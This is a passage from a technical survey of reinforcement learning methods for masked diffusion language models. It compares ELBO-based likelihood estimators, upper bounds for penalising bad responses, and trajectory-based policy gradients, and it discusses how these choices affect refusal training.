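Developers choose among three common estimators of the penalty, known as k1, k2 and k3. If δ is the log-likelihood of a response under the current model minus its log-likelihood under the reference, they are

$$k_1 = \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2, \qquad k_3 = e^{-\delta} - 1 + \delta$$

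GRPO usually estimates KL divergence with k3, which contains an exponential. ESPO puts ELBOs into δ without dividing by length, so k3 would bring back the noise problem. Noise with a variance of 12.5 multiplies the exponential term in k3 by about 500 on average, but adds only about 6 to k2.

The estimators also have different gradients, even with exact likelihoods. The gradient of the log-likelihood averages to zero over the model's own responses, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1. The gradient of k1 is therefore zero on average, so k1 does not hold the model near the reference. On average, k2 gives the correct gradient, while k3 gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses.

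Ou, Han and colleagues compared all three estimators on Sudoku. With k1, the reward fluctuated and then fell to zero. With k3, the reward stayed low, and the gradient had rare but extreme spikes. Training with k2 was stable and reached the highest reward, so ESPO uses k2.

### Fixing the masking levels

In *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to remove the noise in ELBO estimates at its source. They measured these estimates on 1,000 texts and found that most of the variance came from the random choice of masking level, and much less from the choice of which tokens to mask at a given level. The average score changed smoothly with the level, and its curve had a similar shape for different texts.

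The ELBO is the area under that curve, which numerical integration can estimate from a few well-chosen points. Their method, group diffusion policy optimization (GDPO), uses Gaussian quadrature, which fixes the levels and their weights in advance. Only the masks are random, one per level.

The standard three-point rule uses masking levels of about 0.11, 0.5 and 0.89, with weights of 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. For the earlier invented 100-token response, the average scores at these levels are about −30, −100 and −170, and their weighted average is the correct ELBO of −100. Choosing three levels at random would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 30. GDPO still masks each token independently, so the number of masked tokens varies around its target, which leaves a standard deviation of about 10. Masking a fixed number of tokens at each level would remove this remaining variation.

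Real curves aren't straight, so fixed levels introduce a small systematic error but reduce noise. Rojas and colleagues tested this tradeoff on 1,000 texts, estimating each text's ELBO 16 times and comparing the results with an estimate from 1,024 random draws. The fixed levels gave smaller errors and less variance, and two or three levels were enough for most of the benefit.

Their theory offers weaker support. The proof that variance falls especially fast assumes that the network's log-probabilities vary less as the developer adds levels. But the number of levels is a setting of the estimator and does not affect the network's predictions. The rates also apply to large numbers of levels, whereas GDPO uses three.

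Zhu and colleagues found that the variance of the preference score ranged only from 0.62 to 1.26 across fixed masking levels from 0.2 to 0.8, so the masks cause a similar amount of noise at each of these levels. Rojas and colleagues found much the same for a single model's ELBO, except that the variance rises near level 0 and disappears when every token is masked. Zhu and colleagues' figures are not evidence against GDPO's account, because each comes from repeated estimates at a single level and so excludes any noise from changing the level.

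The VRPO ablation is consistent with GDPO in that the random choice of level is the main source of noise. Spreading four draws over four levels gave less than a third of the variance of four draws at one level, even with shared masks. Using the same single level every time would keep the variance low but bias the estimate. At level 0.2, the invented response scores about −46 on average, while its ELBO is −100. GDPO's weighted combination avoids that bias without making the level random.

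GDPO divides by length only outside the exponential, leaving the exponent in the undivided form that Ou, Han and colleagues called unusable. Rojas and colleagues trained with it, but they report that GDPO usually needs a lower learning rate than diffu-GRPO and can otherwise diverge. A lower learning rate makes updates smaller and keeps the current and old models closer together, which reduces both the difference in the exponent and its noise.

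With 256-token responses, GDPO outscored diffu-GRPO on GSM8K (82.8 to 81.1), MATH500 (39.6 to 38.6), Countdown (74.2 to 32.0) and Sudoku (26.4 to 16.7). Both methods started from a fine-tuned LLaDA. The Countdown lead may partly reflect long training, since Rojas and colleagues continued each run until the reward levelled off, which took very long on that task. A separate Countdown test is more informative because it varied only the ELBO estimator. In that test, using three fixed noise levels beat random sampling, even when random sampling used more passes.

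### More draws in constant memory

When levels are random, taking more draws reduces noise, but memory soon limits the number of draws. The gradient of the ratio depends on the average of all the draws, so a standard implementation stores the intermediate results of every pass until it has computed the ratio. In *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) could fit only two to four draws on their H800 processors this way.

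Their method, boundary-guided policy optimization (BGPO), replaces the ratio with a sum in which each draw has its own term. Let d_j be the current model's score on draw j minus the old model's score on the same masks, and let  be the advantage. Each of the n draws contributes

$$g_j = \begin{cases} \hat{A}\,(1 + d_j)/n & \text{if } \hat{A} \ge 0 \\ \hat{A}\,e^{d_j}/n & \text{if } \hat{A} < 0 \end{cases}$$

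The sum never exceeds the original objective, which multiplies the advantage by the exponential of the average d_j. For good responses this follows because e^d is never less than 1 + d, and for bad ones it follows from Jensen's inequality. The training code can compute each term's gradient separately, add it to a running total and discard the intermediate results, so memory use doesn't depend on the number of draws.

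A developer could also keep the original ratio and still save memory. The code would first compute the ratio without storing anything for the backward pass, then go through the draws again and multiply each draw's gradient by that ratio. This takes an extra forward pass per draw but needs no new objective.

In BGPO's main setting, the model is updated once on each batch and then generates new responses, so the current and old models are identical when the gradient is computed. Every d_j is therefore zero and the ratio is exactly 1. Inflation and accidental clipping disappear, and the gradient is the same as for the original objective. The gradient is still noisy, but more draws reduce the noise. BGPO uses 16 draws for most tasks and 32 for Sudoku.

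BGPO can also make several updates per batch, but averaging over draws then no longer reduces the inflation for bad responses, because BGPO takes the exponential of each draw separately. Suppose the difference on a single draw has a variance of 4. With 16 draws, the exponential of the average is too high by a factor of 1.13, but the average of the exponentials is too high by a factor of 7.4. The terms for good responses contain no exponential, so they don't have this problem.

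Lin and colleagues compared BGPO with diffu-GRPO and with an online version of VRPO, which is the closest thing to a test of Zhu and colleagues' suggestion. The online VRPO used four draws, or two for code. All the models started from LLaDA 8B Instruct, and the figures are for the best checkpoint.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Sudoku | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 79.3 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
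| diffu-GRPO | 43.1 | 82.1 | 47.0 | 40.3 | 26.7 | 53.1 |
| Online VRPO | 44.1 | 83.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 | 26.1 | 84.8 |
| BGPO, two updates per batch | 44.9 | 84.5 | 47.4 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 84.8 |
| BGPO, one update per batch | 45.7 | 84.3 | 47.6 | 41.7 | 26.9 | 87.5 |

Online VRPO beat diffu-GRPO on four of the six tests, so its techniques seem useful in reinforcement learning despite the bias. BGPO's further gains are mostly small. The methods hardly differ on Sudoku, where ESPO reported its largest improvement, but the base model's score varies between studies, so comparisons across them are unreliable.

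Lin and colleagues also varied the number of draws in BGPO.

| Draws | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 83.5 |
| 2 | 44.1 | 82.5 |
| 4 | 44.1 | 83.0 |
| 8 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| 16 | 45.7 | 84.3 |

The BGPO paper describes the improvement as consistent, although the GSM8K score fell when the number of draws rose from one to two and recovered only at eight. One draw achieved most of the gain on both tests. The gradients became clearly more accurate with more draws, judged against a gradient computed from 256 draws. BGPO chooses masking levels at random and masks each token independently, which is the noisier form of the estimator, so fixing the levels or the number of masked tokens might achieve the same accuracy with fewer draws.

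### Saving time on generation

*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) reduces the time spent generating responses, which makes up most of training time. Its method, spatio-temporal pruning, copies 5% of the tokens from a response the model wrote earlier and lets the model fill in the rest. It never copies tokens from the final answer, because the model could then earn the reward without solving the problem. It also replaces the last 5% of decoding steps with a single step that fills in every remaining token.

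Liu and colleagues report 13.1% less training time than diffu-GRPO. They also report higher accuracy than GRPO with the ELBO, including a relative improvement of up to 81.7% on logic puzzles.

They also prove that pruning lowers the variance of the ELBO estimate, and that the variance of the ELBO difference sets an upper bound on the bias of the GRPO loss. The bound assumes the estimated ELBO differences stay within a fixed range. The reduction in variance is probably small at these settings. Copied tokens drop out of the ELBO, so the scored part of the response is 5% shorter. If the noise is proportional to length, its variance falls by about 10%, and an inflation factor of 1.65 becomes 1.57.

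### Keeping the bound close to the likelihood

None of these methods stops the bound gap from widening during training. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiPOD* that this widening is the main cause of instability, because the gradient of the ELBO no longer points in the right direction once the gap is large.

Their remedy is to raise the ELBO of the model's own responses, regardless of reward, alongside the usual update. If g_i is the usual gradient for response i in a batch of m, the model follows

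$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[g_i + \beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathcal{B}_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

with β at 0.05 in the language experiments. When g_i is the advantage times the gradient of the ELBO, this simply adds 0.05 to every advantage. In the earlier group of three refusals and one set of instructions, the advantages without division by the standard deviation would change from 0.25 and −0.75 to 0.30 and −0.70. A group of four refusals, which normally teaches the model nothing, would now contribute a small update.

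Reinforcing every response can help because the gradient of the log-likelihood averages zero over the model's own responses, so on average the extra term can only shrink the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO. For the same reason, the k1 penalty, which lowers the ELBO of these responses, tends to widen the gap. This may be why ESPO's k1 run collapsed.

This argument holds only if the responses are sampled from the random-order model that the ELBO describes. In practice they come from the decoder, so the extra term would also train the random-order model to imitate the decoder's output. That could reduce the decoding gap, but it might also reinforce the decoder's tendencies.

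Jiang and colleagues measured the gap exactly in a model with two tokens and two possible values for each. It grew substantially when they trained with the ELBO in place of the likelihood, and less with SPG, a method that uses an upper bound for bad responses. Adding DiPOD kept the gap small in both cases. On LLaDA 8B Instruct, with 256-token responses, the accuracies were:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
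|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO in place of the likelihood | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The puzzle scores rose far more than the mathematics scores, as they did with ESPO. Jiang and colleagues warn that results can differ substantially between random seeds, and they used the same seeds as SPG's published code to keep the comparison fair. The results on LLaDA don't show that a growing gap caused the poor scores, because the gap was measured directly only in the two-token model. ESPO scored 82.0 on Countdown at the same response length without this regularizer, so noise or the form of the ratio could account for much of the 12.5.

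## Making a response less likely when only a lower bound is known

Safety training has to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely, and the ELBO suits the first task better than the second. If training raises a refusal's ELBO to −1, the random-order model writes that refusal with a probability of at least e^−1, or 0.37. Lowering a harmful answer's ELBO doesn't guarantee that the answer becomes less likely, because its log-likelihood can be anywhere above the bound.

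### A bound that falls while the likelihood rises

Suppose the two-token response from earlier is a harmful answer. With neither token visible, the probability of *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.89 during training, and that of *b* falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The probability of *a* given *b* falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while that of *b* given *a* stays at 0.9.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when *a* comes first | 0.45 | 0.80 |
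| Probability when *b* comes first | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| ELBO | −0.97 | −1.61 |
| Likelihood | 0.385 | 0.425 |

The ELBO has fallen by 0.64, so a loss built on it would improve, but the harmful answer has become more likely. A decoder that starts with *a* and samples from the network's probabilities now produces that answer 80% of the time, up from 45%.

This can happen because the ELBO averages logarithms, so one very unlikely order pulls the average down however likely the other is. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a two-token model. If one predicted probability for a token falls to zero, the ELBO becomes minus infinity, even if another predicted probability for the same token is still high. The ELBO is also more sensitive to small probabilities than to large ones, so lowering it tends to reduce probabilities that were already low.

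The guarantee for refusals is also limited, because raising the ELBO ensures only a higher minimum likelihood. If training reversed the change in the table, this minimum would rise from 0.20 to 0.38, but the actual likelihood would fall from 0.425 to 0.385.

The example shows only that this is possible; it was not observed in a trained language model. An update that makes a harmful answer less likely in every order lowers both the ELBO and the likelihood, and this may be the usual case because all the orders share the same network weights. Jiang and colleagues saw the gap between the bound and the likelihood widen during training, but only in a model small enough to calculate the likelihood exactly.

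### An upper bound for bad responses

Wang and colleagues' method, sandwiched policy gradient (SPG), uses a different bound for each direction. It raises the ELBO of responses that scored above their group's average and lowers an upper bound on the likelihood of those that scored below it. With U as the upper bound and the advantage equal to the reward minus the group average, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{SPG}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i \times \begin{cases}\mathcal{B}_\theta(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } \hat{A}_i \ge 0\\ \mathcal{U}_\theta(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } \hat{A}_i < 0\end{cases}\right]$$

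Multiplying by a negative advantage reverses the inequality, so if the upper bound is valid, SPG's objective never exceeds the one that exact likelihoods would give. If SPG used the ELBO for both positive and negative advantages, its objective could be too high or too low. SPG uses no importance ratio, clipping or drift penalty.

The upper bound comes from the Rényi variational bound, a general result in probability theory. Applied to a random-order model, it raises the response's probability along each order to a power γ of at least 1 (β in Wang and colleagues' notation), averages the results, and then takes the logarithm:

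$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\Big[\frac{1}{L!}\sum_{\sigma}\pi_\sigma(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\Big] \;\ge\; \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

At a power of 1, the bound equals the exact log-likelihood. Higher powers give more weight to the most likely orders. In the two-token example with a power of 2, the harmful update raises the bound from −0.94 to −0.57, so a method that minimized the bound would avoid that update.

This form is too expensive for long responses, because calculating the probability along one order of 256 tokens takes 256 passes through the network. SPG instead treats each token separately:

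$$\tilde{\mathcal{U}}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \mathbb{E}_{t,M}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\,\mathbf{1}[i \in M]\;\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{\setminus M})^{\gamma}\Big]$$

The indicator **1**[i ∈ M] is 1 if token i is masked and 0 otherwise, so a few random masks are enough to estimate the whole expression.

### Why the computed quantity is not a proven ceiling

When the bound is split into tokens, Wang and colleagues' proof needs an additional constant to keep the result above the log-likelihood, unless the power is at least as large as the number of tokens. They leave the constant out of training because it doesn't depend on the model's parameters and so doesn't affect the gradient. Without it, though, the remaining expression can fall below the log-likelihood.

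The constant is also very large. For a masking process with L tokens, K equal steps and a power of γ, it is L² log K / γ, or about 212,000 with 256 tokens, 128 steps and a power of 1.5. Since a log-likelihood never exceeds 0, the bound does not exclude any possible value once this constant is included.

In the two-token example, the token-by-token expression doesn't prevent the harmful update. With a power of 1, the expression falls from −0.86 to −1.16 while the log-likelihood rises from −0.95 to −0.86. The update would therefore register as progress under SPG, as it does under the ELBO.

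For each token, SPG's gradient gives more weight to contexts in which the model already gives that token a high probability. After the update in the example, the model predicts *a* with probability 0.89 when nothing is visible and 0.2 when *b* is visible. The ELBO gives these two predictions equal weight in its gradient with respect to log-probabilities. SPG's expression gives 82% of the weight to the first, which is the prediction the decoder relies on. Further training would therefore act most strongly against the most likely way of generating the harmful answer.

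The estimate of this expression is biased because the logarithm is taken after averaging. Wang and colleagues tried a looser bound that removes the bias, but it performed worse. They use only two masked versions of each response, which also weakens the weighting by confidence. If a token is masked in only one version, there is no second prediction to compare with the first, so the power cancels out of the token's gradient.

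They therefore average the upper-bound expression and the ELBO for bad responses, with equal weights. They prove that some mixture has a less noisy gradient than either part alone, but the best weight differs between parameters, and the experiments use equal weights throughout. The mixture produced smaller and steadier gradients in training. It also keeps a small gradient on predictions where the upper-bound expression alone would give almost no gradient.

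### Masks that follow the decoder

SPG also draws its masks differently. It divides the response into the same 32-token blocks as the decoder and chooses one block at random. It leaves earlier blocks visible, masks later blocks completely, and masks random tokens within the chosen block. For the six-token refusal with blocks of three, two possible inputs are:

| Chosen block | Response |
|---|---|
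| First | I □ help □ □ □ |
| Second | I can't help □ that □ |

The masked responses therefore look more like those the decoder encounters, which narrows the decoding gap. Like d1, SPG masks a small share of the prompt, here 15%, and it masks the same share of the visible blocks.

### How much the upper bound contributes

Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA 8B Instruct on mathematics, puzzles and code, but not on refusals. The table gives percentage accuracy with 256-token responses. They ran the other methods in the table themselves, using their own reimplementation of UniGRPO, whose code was not public.

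| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B Instruct | 77.2 | 32.4 | 16.8 | 27.7 |
| diffu-GRPO | 80.6 | 36.0 | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| wd1 | 81.5 | 37.4 | 52.3 | 32.1 |
| UniGRPO | 82.5 | 37.4 | 43.0 | 67.0 |
| SPG, upper bound only | 83.8 | 37.6 | 71.5 | 87.1 |
| SPG, mixture | 86.1 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The Sudoku scores are for prompts with three worked examples, and none of the test puzzles shares a solution with the training puzzles. On code, the mixture scored 50.6 on MBPP, compared with 45.9 for the best earlier method, but it scored slightly lower than UniGRPO on HumanEval (39.0 against 39.6).

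These results are somewhat biased toward SPG, because Wang and colleagues chose its power separately for each task by test accuracy. They also used test accuracy to choose the best checkpoint for every method.

A more direct test changes only the treatment of bad responses. These scores are averages over three response lengths.

| Treatment of bad responses | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
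|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the upper bound | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO worked well even though this doesn't guarantee a lower likelihood, and it accounts for most of the improvement over ignoring bad responses. The upper bound alone added between 2 and 4 points on the puzzles and lost 0.7 on MATH500. The mixture scored highest on all four tests, but some of its leads over the ELBO are small enough to be due to chance.

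On Sudoku, the reward for the ELBO version rose quickly and then levelled off. The upper-bound version learned more slowly and less steadily but reached a higher final reward. Wang and colleagues argue that the ELBO version levelled off because the ELBO doesn't control the likelihood. That is plausible, but reward curves don't show whether the likelihoods of bad responses stayed high.

The scores at different powers suggest that the weighting matters more than having an upper bound. With the upper bound alone, a power of 1 gave 86.1 on Sudoku, but a power of 1.5 gave 37.7, far below the ELBO's 82.4. On Countdown, the best score in this comparison was 71.5, with a power of 0.5, where the Rényi formula no longer gives an upper bound.

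On Countdown, the choice of masks mattered more than the choice of bound. Replacing random masks with block-wise ones raised the mixture's score from 62.8 to 69.9 and the upper-bound version's from 45.4 to 69.3, while replacing the ELBO with the mixture gained only 2.8 points. Neither change made much difference on MATH500. SPG still outperformed the other methods when Wang and colleagues changed the block size, removed the blocks or filled in tokens at random, so the benefit didn't depend on using the same decoder in training and testing.

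A developer can also avoid the asymmetry by never lowering a likelihood. Adding a constant to the rewards can make them all nonnegative, so that training raises the ELBO of every response, but by different amounts. Wang and colleagues tried this with two training objectives, which scored only 25.4 and 31.6 on Countdown, compared with 69.9 for the mixture. These results suggest that in safety training, reinforcing refusals may be a poor substitute for penalizing harmful answers.

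### Whether DPO's symmetry removes the problem

VRPO uses the ELBO for rejected responses too. Zhu and colleagues credit the symmetry of the DPO loss and the smoothness of the sigmoid function σ with reducing the approximation error, but they do not prove or measure either effect.

Smoothness limits the size of the error but doesn't ensure that the score moves in the right direction. Suppose the response in the first table is the rejected one, and the preferred response hasn't changed. With β at 0.2, as in LLaDA 1.5, the ELBO-based score rises from 0 to 0.13, but the exact score falls to −0.02. The update has made the harmful answer more likely, yet DPO would treat the pair as partly learned.

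Symmetry cancels changes in the bound gap only when they are equal for both responses. Equal changes are most plausible early in training, while the trained model is still close to the reference, and for responses of similar length and wording. They are much less plausible when a short refusal is paired with a long harmful answer.

DPO also pushes the refusal's ELBO up and the harmful answer's ELBO down. Raising an ELBO tends to raise the response's likelihood most under the unmasking orders where it was lowest, which narrows the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. Lowering an ELBO tends to do the reverse. If the gap narrows for the refusal and widens for the harmful answer, the two errors add up, and the score overstates how much the model has learned to prefer the refusal.

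SPG's idea could in principle extend to DPO. To avoid overstating the score, a developer would use lower bounds for the trained model's likelihood of the preferred response and the reference model's likelihood of the rejected response, and upper bounds for the other two likelihoods. The upper bounds would have to be valid and tight enough to be useful. Sharing masks between the two models would probably cancel less noise, because their estimates would no longer use the same formula.

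### Exact likelihoods can still produce fewer refusals

Better bounds would not solve every problem with DPO. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that DPO could make autoregressive models refuse less often, even though these models' likelihoods can be computed exactly. DPO rewards a larger difference between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can improve while both become less likely. Razin and colleagues call a fall in the preferred response's likelihood "likelihood displacement". The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be harmful.

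They first produced the effect with single prompts and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

They then trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses per prompt. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. The table shows refusal rates on the training prompts. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

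| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training pushed down one refusal in favour of another. Razin and colleagues trace the problem to the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it predicts each next token. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the sums of these vectors for the preferred and rejected responses, their similarity score is

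$$\text{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \lVert h^+ \rVert^2$$

A high score means that making the rejected response less likely will probably make the preferred one less likely too. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, and training on either kind alone also reduced refusals.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the decline and increased refusals. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response also prevented the decline, but increased refusals less. LLaDA 1.5's training included a small loss term of this kind. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from a range of models did not cause displacement.

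Razin and colleagues studied only autoregressive models, but DPO also trains a masked diffusion model to widen the difference. The two problems also call for different kinds of preference pairs. Pairing two similar refusals makes changes in the bound gap more likely to cancel but increases the risk of displacement, while pairing a refusal with a harmful answer has the opposite effects.

Displacement is also harder to detect in a diffusion model, because a fall in a refusal's ELBO doesn't prove that its likelihood has fallen. A developer can check for both problems during training by using the decoder planned for deployment to generate responses to harmful prompts, then counting the refusals.

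## Reinforcement learning on the denoising steps themselves

One-pass estimates and ELBOs both start from a finished response and approximate how likely the model was to write it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the response during training, so the developer can record which tokens it filled in at each step. The network gave an exact probability for each of those tokens. Several methods train on these step probabilities and need no lower bound, but the full calculation takes one pass through the network per denoising step.

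### The probability of a trajectory

The trajectory of a response is the sequence of partly filled states that led to it. Let z_0 be the fully masked response, z_t the response after step t, and U_t the positions that the decoder fills in at step t. Over T steps, the probability of the trajectory is

$$\pi(z_1, \ldots, z_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\,\prod_{i \in U_t} \pi(y_i \mid x, z_{t-1})$$

The decoder samples the tokens of one step independently, so multiplying their probabilities gives the exact probability of that step. In the earlier run that produced "I can't help with that.", the network computes the probabilities of "I" and the full stop from the fully masked response, those of "can't" and "help" with two tokens visible, and those of "with" and "that" with four visible. The network's input changes at every step, so the calculation takes three passes.

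The trajectory probability describes the decoder better than the ELBO does. In the two-token example, a decoder that always starts with *a* has a trajectory log-probability of log 0.45, or −0.799, the true figure for that decoder. The ELBO is −0.969 because it also covers the order that starts with *b*. The trajectory probability also correctly rises, from 0.45 to 0.80, under the update that lowered the ELBO of a harmful answer while making the decoder more likely to write it.

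A response may have many possible trajectories, and adding up their probabilities is still too expensive. Training doesn't need the total, because the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{t-1})\Big]$$

The average runs over trajectories that the model generates, so more common routes to a response appear more often in the sample. Ma and colleagues describe the same idea in reinforcement learning terms, with each denoising step as an action and the trajectory as a series of decisions.

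The formula assumes that the decoder samples its tokens. A decoder that always takes the most probable token produces only one trajectory per prompt, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Developers therefore sample during training and usually switch to greedy decoding for tests. The formula also omits the choice of positions. This is harmless if the decoder chooses positions at random, but a confidence-based decoder chooses them using the model's own probabilities, so the gradient should include that choice.

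The main obstacle is computation. Writing a 256-token response two tokens at a time takes 128 steps, so in the earlier example of eight responses and eight updates, GRPO would need 10,240 passes, as many as with 128 draws per ELBO. *Inpainting-Guided Policy Optimization for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) calls keeping full trajectories and differentiating through them prohibitive. Memory use is manageable, though, because the gradient is a sum over steps and the training code can process them one at a time, as BGPO does with its draws.

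### Training on every step, and on the order

In *Reinforcing the Diffusion Chain of Lateral Thought with Diffusion Language Models*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) do the full computation, taking a gradient for every denoising step. They treat the partly filled states as a kind of reasoning that need not run from left to right, and they reward only the final answer.

Their method also trains the choice of positions. An added module gives each masked position i a score h_i, and the decoder draws K positions one after another without replacement. Under this rule, known as the Plackett–Luce model, the probability of drawing positions u_1 to u_K in that order is

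$$\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(h_{u_k})}{\sum_{j\ \text{not yet drawn}}\exp(h_j)}$$

If three positions have weights exp(h) of 2, 1 and 1, the chance of drawing the first and then the second is 2/4 × 1/2 = 0.25. Multiplying this by the token probabilities gives the complete probability of the step.

Trained this way, LLaDA 8B gained 9.8 points on GSM8K (to 88.1%) and 5.7 on MATH (to 44.6%). It gained more on code, with 11.4 points on MBPP (to 51.6%) and 19.5 on HumanEval (to 59.1%). These gains combine the effects of exact step probabilities and a learned order, so they don't show how much each contributed.

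*dUltra* (Chen, Ratliff and colleagues, 2025) learns the order mainly to save time. Most open masked diffusion models fill in fewer than five tokens per pass, to limit clashes between tokens predicted together. dUltra adds a planner that gives each masked position its own probability of being filled in next, so the number of tokens filled in can vary from step to step. If two positions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the probability that the decoder fills in only the first is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

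GRPO trains the planner and the language model together. The reward combines correctness, the number of steps and a distillation term from a teacher model. Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs between accuracy and speed on mathematics and code than other methods for faster decoding. Those methods are decoding heuristics and distilled models, so the result doesn't show whether step probabilities train a model better than ELBOs.

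### Sampling a few steps

Zhan (2025), in *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models*, avoids most of the passes by scoring a random selection of steps. The method, amortized group relative policy optimization (AGRPO), gives each step its own ratio. Without clipping, the objective is

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat{A}_i\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_{i,t}\Big], \qquad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(z_{i,t}\mid x, z_{i,t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(z_{i,t}\mid x, z_{i,t-1})}$$

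The inner sum is an average over steps, so the average over a random sample of steps is an unbiased estimate of it. Unlike an ELBO-based ratio, each ratio is exact, and the noise comes only from the random choice of steps.

In the main experiments, the model generates 384 tokens in 128 steps, and AGRPO scores 24 of those steps. It makes one update per batch and uses no drift penalty, so it needs no separate passes for the old or reference model. To reduce noise, Zhan spreads the selected steps over the whole trajectory and favours those where the model was uncertain, with a weight that corrects for the uneven sampling. On Countdown, this made training faster and steadier, but the final reward was about the same.

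Since generation takes so long, additional steps are cheap at first. In Zhan's measurements on GSM8K, generation took between 43 and 47 seconds per training step, however many denoising steps AGRPO scored. The other times, in seconds, were:

| Steps scored, out of 128 | Loss and gradients | Whole training step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 44.8 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 53.7 |
| 32 | 28.2 | 72.4 |
| 128 | 112.4 | 158.1 |

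Scoring 32 steps instead of two took about 60% longer, but the model needed far fewer updates to reach the same reward. Scoring all 128 took more than twice as long as scoring 32 and sped up learning only slightly.

### Merging neighbouring steps

*d2* (Wang, Turok and colleagues, 2025) scores every token but merges neighbouring steps. Its estimator for ordinary masked diffusion models, d2-StepMerge, cuts the trajectory into N equal segments and makes one pass for each. It scores all the tokens in a segment as if the decoder had filled them in together at the segment's start. The estimate is the same as diffu-GRPO's one-pass estimate when there is one segment, and becomes exact when there are as many segments as steps.

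In the earlier two-word example, the updated model generates "Sorry, no" with probability 0.3. StepMerge estimates this probability as 0.25 with one segment and correctly as 0.3 with two. It has no sampling noise, but it ignores how tokens within a segment depend on one another.

For a response of L tokens, Wang, Turok and colleagues prove a limit on the divergence D_N between the exact and merged trajectory probabilities:

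$$D_N \le L\log\Big(\frac{T}{N}+1\Big) + L\,\epsilon$$

Here ε measures how much skipping steps within a segment can change the predictions. The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. For 256 tokens, 128 steps and eight segments, the first term alone is 725, whereas the log-probability of a typical LLaDA trajectory of that length is about −33. With 128 segments the true error is zero, but the first term is still 177. The paper's measurements are more informative, with the divergence falling steadily on all four test sets as N increased.

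They used eight segments for GSM8K and 16 for MATH500, Countdown and Sudoku. On Sudoku, training was unreliable with small values of N, but 16 segments did about as well as 32 or 64. The Sudoku responses took 64 steps, so using 64 segments makes the calculation exact, and a quarter of those passes was enough. Zhan likewise found that scoring about a quarter of the steps worked best.

TraceRL, from *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also merges steps. For the coding version of Dream, which wrote one token per step, it merged every eight steps into one. Block diffusion models need even fewer passes because their attention pattern lets one pass handle a step from every block. With blocks of four tokens, a response of any length needs at most four passes.

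TraceRL can also train a value model, a second network that predicts the reward from a partly filled response. The methods above give every step of a response the same advantage, whether or not it affected the outcome. With a value model, a step that raises the expected reward can receive more credit than one that makes no difference. In Wang, Yang and colleagues' tests, adding the value model reduced fluctuations during training.

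Applying TraceRL to SDAR, a family of block diffusion models, raised the 4B model's score on MATH500 from 70.2% to 75.6% and the 8B model's from 74.3% to 78.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 8B model rose from 18.5% to 25.9%.

### Exact trajectories in one pass

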